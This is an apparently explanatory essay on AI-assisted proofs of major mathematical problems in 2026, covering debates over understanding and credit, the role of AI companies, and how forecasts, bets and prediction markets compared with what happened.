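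Tao calls a proof digested when people have understood, simplified and explained its ideas. On November 20 he ranked that day's three announcements by this standard, with the Euler proof first, the proof for Navier–Stokes without an outside force second, and the Riemann proof last. He expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest. At first look, it seemed to draw on the full power of the Langlands program, a network of results and conjectures that connects number theory with highly symmetric functions.

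Tao had raised a deeper worry on September 3, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. The problem's value lay largely in those advances, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, and learning whether the equations can blow up would change little for them. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao explained how this contamination can happen. A research project has one explicit goal, the proof, and several unstated ones, such as recording where the authors got stuck, citing earlier work and making the authors better at solving problems. People tend to meet the unstated goals while working on the proof, but an AI system can produce the proof without meeting them.

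The difficulty with this argument is that mathematicians had long rewarded people for proving theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (April 2025) described careers as measured by what kinds of theorems people can prove, and how many. If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2020, colleagues would surely have celebrated before more than a handful could follow the proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, by the mathematician Yates (2026), applied the same standard to the AI-assisted proof and called it perhaps the most momentous event in modern mathematics.

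Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, has the best answer to the charge of inconsistency. Proofs were a good stand-in for understanding as long as people could not produce proofs without understanding. On September 18, Sanderson (2026) proposed in *If math is more than proof* that universities also give credit for what he calls motivated explanations, which answer the question "how would you think of that?" A proof usually begins with definitions, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, and may start from a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson conceded that he has an obvious bias, and that judging explanations will always be partly subjective because no software will ever check them the way Lean checks proofs. He also noted that Gowers spent about half his working time for five years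 editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, and felt free to do so partly because he already had a Fields Medal.

People can also come to understand a proof after a machine has found it. Mathematicians explained the unit distance proof in a companion paper. On November 22, two days after the Riemann proof was released, Rubinstein posted the second version of a 265-page working guide to it, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide deduces the original Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. By November 25 he was also reporting on a shortened version of the proof.

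The proof may be easier to understand than it first seemed. Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke and said he had made the text long on purpose. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify the argument and has promised to do his best to understand and explain it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects this work to take years, according to Torres.

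It was fair to say in November that the Riemann proof had taught people little, but that was an early judgment. Even good explanations would not remove every worry. In July, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers asked readers to imagine a pandemic that killed every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears that AI could have a similar effect within a decade or two if people lose the motivation to spend years becoming experts.

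### Who deserves the credit

Another objection is that people did the important work and used AI as a tool. This objection fits two earlier Google DeepMind systems well. FunSearch, which the company described in *Nature* in 2023, worked on the cap set problem, a generalization of a question about the card game Set. Players look among 81 cards for three that match or differ in the right way, and the largest collection without such a trio has 20 cards. Mathematicians treat the cards as points in a four-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction, where a trio is three points in a line. The cap set problem asks how large a collection without such a line can be in a grid with any number of dimensions.

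The researchers wrote a program that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. A language model wrote only the short function that sets the priorities. The researchers' test ran each version of the function, counted the points in the resulting collection, and fed the better versions back to the model as examples to improve on. Most attempts were useless, but after many rounds FunSearch found a collection of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496.

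AlphaEvolve extended the method to longer programs in 2025. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, usually takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex matrices that takes 48 and also works on larger matrices. The saving is small, but nobody had improved on Strassen's count in this setting for 56 years.

People chose these problems because a computer could score every attempt, and they wrote the scoring test. But they did not tell the models what a good answer would look like, so the models deserve some of the credit. In 2026, the unit distance proof and most of OpenAI's October results needed almost no human guidance, so people deserve less of the credit for them. The Riemann proof is an exception, because Alpöge steered Claude for months. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis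 with the help of Claude*, concluded that current AI could not have done it alone.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing mathematicians have to a common position. It grew out of a September 2025 workshop in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not be given to automated systems. One reason is that AI models often fail to cite the published work they draw on. Another is that somebody has to answer for a paper's correctness.

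Gowers attended the workshop but did not sign. In his reply of July 26, he asked what human authorship could mean for the unit distance problem. People had developed the mathematics that the model used and had explained its proof very well, but he thought that nobody should credit a human with the solution itself. He also thought that nothing would be left for a person to take credit or responsibility for if AI systems one day chose problems from the literature, solved them and checked the proofs in Lean. In that case, he suggested, people might mind unnamed theorems no more than they mind unnamed stars.

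Gowers thinks that if one person gets a solution from a single prompt and another takes the trouble to digest it and explain it to other mathematicians, the second should get most of the credit. He also doubts that even this job will remain a human one, since a later model might write the ideal textbook for each reader.

David Holmes, a member of the Leiden working group, suggested a way to resolve this disagreement in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* on November 24. Authorship traditionally combines several roles, including having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions. A language model cannot fill them all. If the roles are separated, Holmes can hold a person responsible for a paper even if Gowers denies that person credit for the idea.

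AI companies have not settled on how to credit authorship. Since May, OpenAI has put only the company's name on its results. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Hexagon, a new website for posting mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of it they understand.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for assessing human work. Evaluators would credit only what standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation, even if a person did the rest by hand. Alpöge would do well under this rule today, but anyone's credit would shrink as the tools improved. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman objects to putting individual credit ahead of the field's progress and suggests viewing all proven mathematics as a product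 of humanity.

The dispute matters a great deal for careers, but it hardly affects whether the results are major contributions. A theorem is just as important if a machine found it, even if that machine learned from people.

### Companies and the aims of mathematics

Some critics worry more about who decides what mathematics is for than about any particular proof. In 2024 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* devoted two issues to whether machines would change mathematics. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, contributed *Automation Compels Mathematicians to Reflect on Our Values* and has continued writing on the theme in his newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*. On June 11, Harris (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that optimists and pessimists share a worry that companies publicize their results, journalists repeat the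 claims uncritically, and the public gets a distorted picture of a subject whose primary goal is to expand human understanding.

Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, took a more hopeful view in the same 2024 issues. His essay, *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*, listed ways formal proofs and related technology can help mathematicians, including correcting mistakes, collaborating and teaching. On this view, mathematicians can adopt the technology for their own purposes. This is easier with Mathlib, which anyone can use and extend, than with the model behind OpenAI's October results, which the company had not released.

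By September, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists had signed a declaration objecting to companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks, which they considered harmful to both mathematics and the people who do it (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The Leiden working group had already warned that researchers might start choosing questions because AI can handle them, even if experts see little deeper significance in those questions.

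*This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026), published on October 12, applied the complaint to OpenAI's October release. Huiberts argued that people who prove a theorem have a duty to explain which steps are new, credit earlier ideas and improve the literature. She wrote that OpenAI did none of this, and that it split the results into far too many papers, failed to attribute ideas properly, left out promised code and wrote proofs that were extremely hard to follow. She regarded the papers as waste from the company's internal benchmarking. She also expected that experts would soon have found similar results anyway, and pointed out that some ChatGPT users already had and were still writing them up.

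Gowers thinks mathematicians have more power than these critics suppose. If a company produced a lot of research that mathematicians found dull, he doubts it could use money to change their minds. In his experience, when mathematicians say that an AI can do one thing but not another, the company tries to make it do the other. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians, including Gowers, about its October release, but Huiberts' complaints suggest that this did little to improve the quality of the papers.

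The choice of problems is also evidence that companies have not imposed their own aims. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for Navier–Stokes, and number theorists had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century. Companies have more influence over how and when results appear and who can use the best models, and Huiberts' criticism is strongest on these points. But it gives little reason to think that a result such as the Unique Games Conjecture is unimportant, however badly OpenAI wrote it up.

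### Whether success carries over to other fields

AI companies also present mathematical results as evidence that their models reason well in general. The Leiden working group called this use of mathematical tasks misleading. Companies often assume that training a model on proofs that Lean can check will also improve its other kinds of reasoning.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, wrote on October 7 that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to judge. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) thought the new model could be a step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. On November 22 he called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that the method would transfer. Alpöge and Claude could check every step in Lean and build on Mathlib's two million lines, and Marcus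 sees nothing comparable in medicine or business. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which in his view led to little outside chess. He also quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a very different conclusion, quoted on November 25 in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself.

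Marcus and Yudkowsky both give great weight to whether somebody can check the answer, and differ mainly over how much important work can be checked. The model that solved the unit distance problem was general-purpose, which counts against Marcus's more dismissive reading, but mathematicians could still check its proof. A programmer can often test new code within minutes, whereas a drug trial takes years and a company may never find out whether another strategy would have worked better.

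## Forecasts, bets and prediction markets compared with what happened

Before 2026, most forecasters expected AI to solve its first Millennium problem in the 2030s or later, though a few came close to the actual date.

Many of the forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities and dates people predict, and Manifold, where people bet play money on whether something will happen and the market price serves as a probability. Others come from surveys, some of which include superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

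### The main forecasts

AI researchers were among the most cautious forecasters. In October 2023 the research organization AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them when AI could do each of 39 tasks. They expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, to take the longest, and gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2050.

By 2025 experts were more optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) reported that the median expert on their panel, LEAP, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The top quarter of experts gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). LEAP (2025) collected these answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September, soon after AI reached gold at the IMO.

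On Metaculus, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) drew 230 forecasters, who put the chance at 38% in November 2025. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which also counted solutions by people, closed at 58% before any of the 2026 proofs. In late 2024, clearthis and Caracoa asked *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, with a deadline of July 2025, and forecasters gave it a 1% chance.

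Two Manifold markets, both titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, had quite different forecasts in July 2025.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Oct. 2023 | When could AI solve a problem such as a Millennium problem? | Even odds by 2050 | Sept. 2026 |
| Metaculus, 73 people | About Nov. 2024 | Will AI solve a Millennium problem before July 2025? | 1% | No |
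| Metaculus, 182 people | Before the 2026 proofs | Will anyone solve another Millennium problem before 2028? | 58% | Navier–Stokes, Sept. 2026 |
| Manifold, first market | July 2025 | When will AI solve a Millennium problem? | 31% for 2025–2029; average date March 2034 | Sept. 2026 |
| Manifold, second market | July 2025 | The same, with no new mathematical insights from people | 55% for 2025–2029 | Sept. 2026 |
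| LEAP experts | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Will AI solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem? | 20.4% by 2030; 60% by 2040 | Proofs in 2026, no prize yet |
| LEAP superforecasters | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | The same | 20.5% by 2030 | Proofs in 2026, no prize yet |
| Metaculus, 230 people | Nov. 2025 | Will AI solve the next Millennium problem? | 38% | Yes, Navier–Stokes |
| Metaculus, 61 people | Nov. 2025 | When will anyone solve the next one? | Sept. 2031 | Sept. 2026 |
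| Metaculus, 21 people | Nov. 2025 | When will anyone prove the Riemann hypothesis? | Dec. 2059 | Nov. 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Autumn 2026 | Will a further Millennium problem fall in 2026? | 10% | Riemann hypothesis, Nov. 2026 |
| Metaculus, as reported by Mowshowitz | Just before Nov. 20, 2026 | When will anyone prove the Riemann hypothesis? | About 2035 | Nov. 2026 |

The last column gives events, which can differ from how a platform settles its question.

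Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Judged by the events of 2026, Metaculus' 58% scores 0.18, its 38% scores 0.38, and the superforecasters' 10% scores 0.81.

A single event can't show that 38% was the wrong probability. The rows also aren't independent, because anyone who expected AI to improve slowly at mathematics would have predicted too late a date for nearly all of them. The small markets deserve the least weight. Of Manifold's two markets, the one with stricter terms is priced 24 points higher, which makes little sense if the same people are pricing both.

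### How the wording can decide the result

LEAP's resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a forecast question or bet is settled, count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explained that before this can happen, a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The Clay institute took seven years to recognize the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026.

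Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the two years would run until September 2028. His 2027 forecast should get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, although AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. He gave 40% for 2030 and suspected that the institute's rules had pulled other people's forecasts down to about 20%. The 2030 question could still resolve either way. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported on December 3 that nobody had yet received a prize for the new proofs and that OpenAI would not seek one.

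Under LEAP's definition of "substantially assist," five mathematicians who specialize in the problem would have to agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. The help Alpöge gave Claude therefore doesn't make the Riemann proof less likely to qualify.

#### A worked example from Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has much stricter criteria. The AI must independently solve a Millennium problem, or show that it is undecidable, and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal.

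The Navier–Stokes proof clearly solves a Millennium problem, but it is harder to judge whether the agents solved it independently. OpenAI's staff directed the agents' work without supplying any mathematical argument. The agents probably qualify if "independently" means without mathematical help, but they don't if it means without any human direction after the start.

Only journal publication remains. Referees would have to assess OpenAI's written version, because a Lean check is not peer review. Mathematicians might instead publish their own, clearer account in a journal, and somebody would then have to decide whether that counted as the AI's proof.

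The Riemann proof fails an earlier requirement, that the AI operate independently. Alpöge steered Claude, so Claude did not do so on any ordinary reading. Publishing a beautifully simplified version in a journal next year wouldn't change that. The question doesn't close until 2070, so it could stay open for decades after AI did most of what its forecasters had in mind.

The median forecast moved from October 2039 in late 2024 to December 2033 in January 2025, then to August 2035 in August 2025. In June 2026, a month after AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, it was December 2035. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and they had to account for journal publication as well as AI's abilities.

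### Two bets

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing about the IMO in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of their bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of "epistemic credit," a measure of how much more seriously people should take his forecasts. The amount depends on the ratio of their probabilities. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, and a factor of two is one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92%, not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

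Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models reached the gold threshold. According to a comment under the post, Christiano confirmed the result and the matching Manifold market resolved to yes. Traders there had been more optimistic than either man. One commenter described betting the price down from 58% to 40% soon after the market opened in 2022.

Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of those contests, and by his definition none did. He counted Problem 6 as the hardest, unless it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted Problem 3. This exception helped him in 2024, when AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3. AlphaProof also took far longer than the contest allows.

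The gold question could have been settled differently under other rules. A commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* proposed accepting any credible public announcement that an AI had answered enough problems correctly. Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?* lists a market, with $1 million in trades, that relied on the websites of two AI competitions to settle the question. Neither OpenAI nor Google had won those competitions, so the same scores might not have been enough for that market to resolve to yes.

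The second bet, made in March 2025, is about research, and is between Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of Epoch AI. Besiroglu wins if the best models of March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025 (Besiroglu 2025, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*). The models must work without detailed mathematical guidance and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge, and has said he will lean toward Besiroglu if the result is unclear.

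Litt offered odds of 3 to 1, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought AI's chance was below 25%. In July 2025, he answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but added that some might soon disappear.

By February 2026, Litt had changed his mind and expected to lose the bet, according to a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He thought he had misjudged even existing models, and that this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. He still doubted whether models could invent a new technique or ask the right question.

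In the First Proof test early that year, mathematicians gave AI companies a week to prove ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers. OpenAI appeared to get five right and Google six. Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that this was better than he had expected. The price on Besiroglu's Manifold market rose from 56% in December 2025 to 63% in April 2026.

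The bet still has more than three years to run. Litt has said that one autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should be enough for Besiroglu to win, but Alpöge guided the actual proof, so it doesn't qualify as autonomous. OpenAI's October results are more relevant because most came from a single prompt and cost far less than $100,000. The remaining question is whether AI can repeatedly do number theory of the required quality.

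### Predictions by mathematicians and AI companies

Tao was right about collaboration, but his estimate of around 2050 for a solution of the Riemann hypothesis was much too late. In a 2023 essay for Microsoft, he predicted that AI in 2026, used properly, would be "a trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI much like a co-author, though Buckmaster's apology for "AI slop" suggests that "trustworthy" was an overstatement.

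In 2000, Gowers predicted in *Rough Structure and Classification* that computers would overtake people at proving theorems within the century. The prediction was bold at the time but now looks cautious.

Buzzard's plans implied that he did not expect a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within five years. In 2024 he began a five-year project to formalize the theorem in Lean, which aimed only to reduce it to results known by the end of the 1980s. Two years after he started, Anthropic had a complete Lean proof for him to examine.

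Epoch AI's suggestion that some FrontierMath Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades already looked wrong by September 2026. A more cautious prediction has held up better. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt discussed the possibility that AI would stay much stronger at some kinds of mathematics than at others. GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% on the hard Erdős problems fits that view.

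Mayland recalled Demis Hassabis saying at the beginning of 2025 that his company, Google DeepMind, might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which would have been the middle of 2026. OpenAI solved one in September 2026, only a few months after that estimate.

In August 2026, three months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Anthropic described asking Claude to attempt the problem. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. According to TechSpot, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that he saw "no pathway" from these approaches to a full proof. He may well have been right about those approaches, since the November proof was developed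 from Stepanov's argument, but people who took his remark as a forecast for the hypothesis were misled.

Meanwhile, funders put money into speeding up progress. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its expMath program in 2025 to develop an AI "co-author" for mathematicians. The AI for Math Fund, backed by the trading firm XTX Markets and run by Renaissance Philanthropy, announced $18 million in grants that year, largely for tools and data that many researchers could share. The start-up Harmonic, which says it is building "mathematical superintelligence," reported gold-level IMO solutions written in Lean in 2025. That November it claimed to have solved Erdős problem 124, but its system had proved an easier version than the one Erdős meant. Another start-up, Math Inc, reported that its Gauss system had finished a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem in three weeks, after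 people had worked on the project for more than a year. The theorem was already known, so Gauss had sped up the checking of mathematics rather than produced a new result.

### Why most forecasts were late

Group forecasts are usually more accurate than this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

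The forecasts were late partly because forecasters judged the problems by how hard people had found them. Mayland estimated that the Millennium problems were about 100 years old on average and noted that people had solved one of the seven. That record is a sensible starting point for predicting the progress of human mathematicians, but it is little help in predicting that of a system that can run 10,000 agents at once. Mayland himself warned that problems people find extremely hard might be easier for a machine.

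Forecasters also had to decide how far to trust AI companies, which profit from optimism about AI. Mayland's forecast of 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median, and Hassabis's remark was the biggest influence on it. Outsiders had good reason to discount such statements after the Erdős embarrassment of October 2025. But company staff had access to unreleased models and could see progress that nobody else could.

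Some published forecasts were out of date. Mowshowitz notes that in July 2026 the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s, and that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date. He thinks that just before the proof they really expected it somewhat before 2035, but nowhere near 2026. A new forecast could be just as wrong. In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated." It later recognized that it should have taken the question as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

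The forecasts that did well mostly allowed for fast progress without depending on how it would happen. The question that stood at 58% didn't require AI to do the work, let alone do it independently. The 1% forecast for July 2025 was also right. Forecasters correctly expected nothing to happen within months, but they misjudged how much could change within two years.

### Current odds on P versus NP

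P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but a very large one seems much harder to solve. The question was still open on November 27, according to EconoTimes' *K33* (2026).

In November 2025 the Metaculus median for a solution was September 2072. A year later, in the week after the Riemann proof, real-money traders gave more than a 50% chance that somebody would settle the problem before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz, who reports the traders' odds, thinks 5% was too low but considers the jump an overreaction. He also reports a 16% chance of a solution before 2027, which he calls too high with 37 days left.

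A rise from 5% to 50% is a 19-fold increase in the odds, from 1:19 to 1:1. For the Riemann proof alone to justify that, it would have to be 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is solved before 2028 as in one where it isn't. That is a lot to conclude from a proof about prime numbers that needed an expert's guidance. The new price is more reasonable if traders also thought they had been underrating AI since September.
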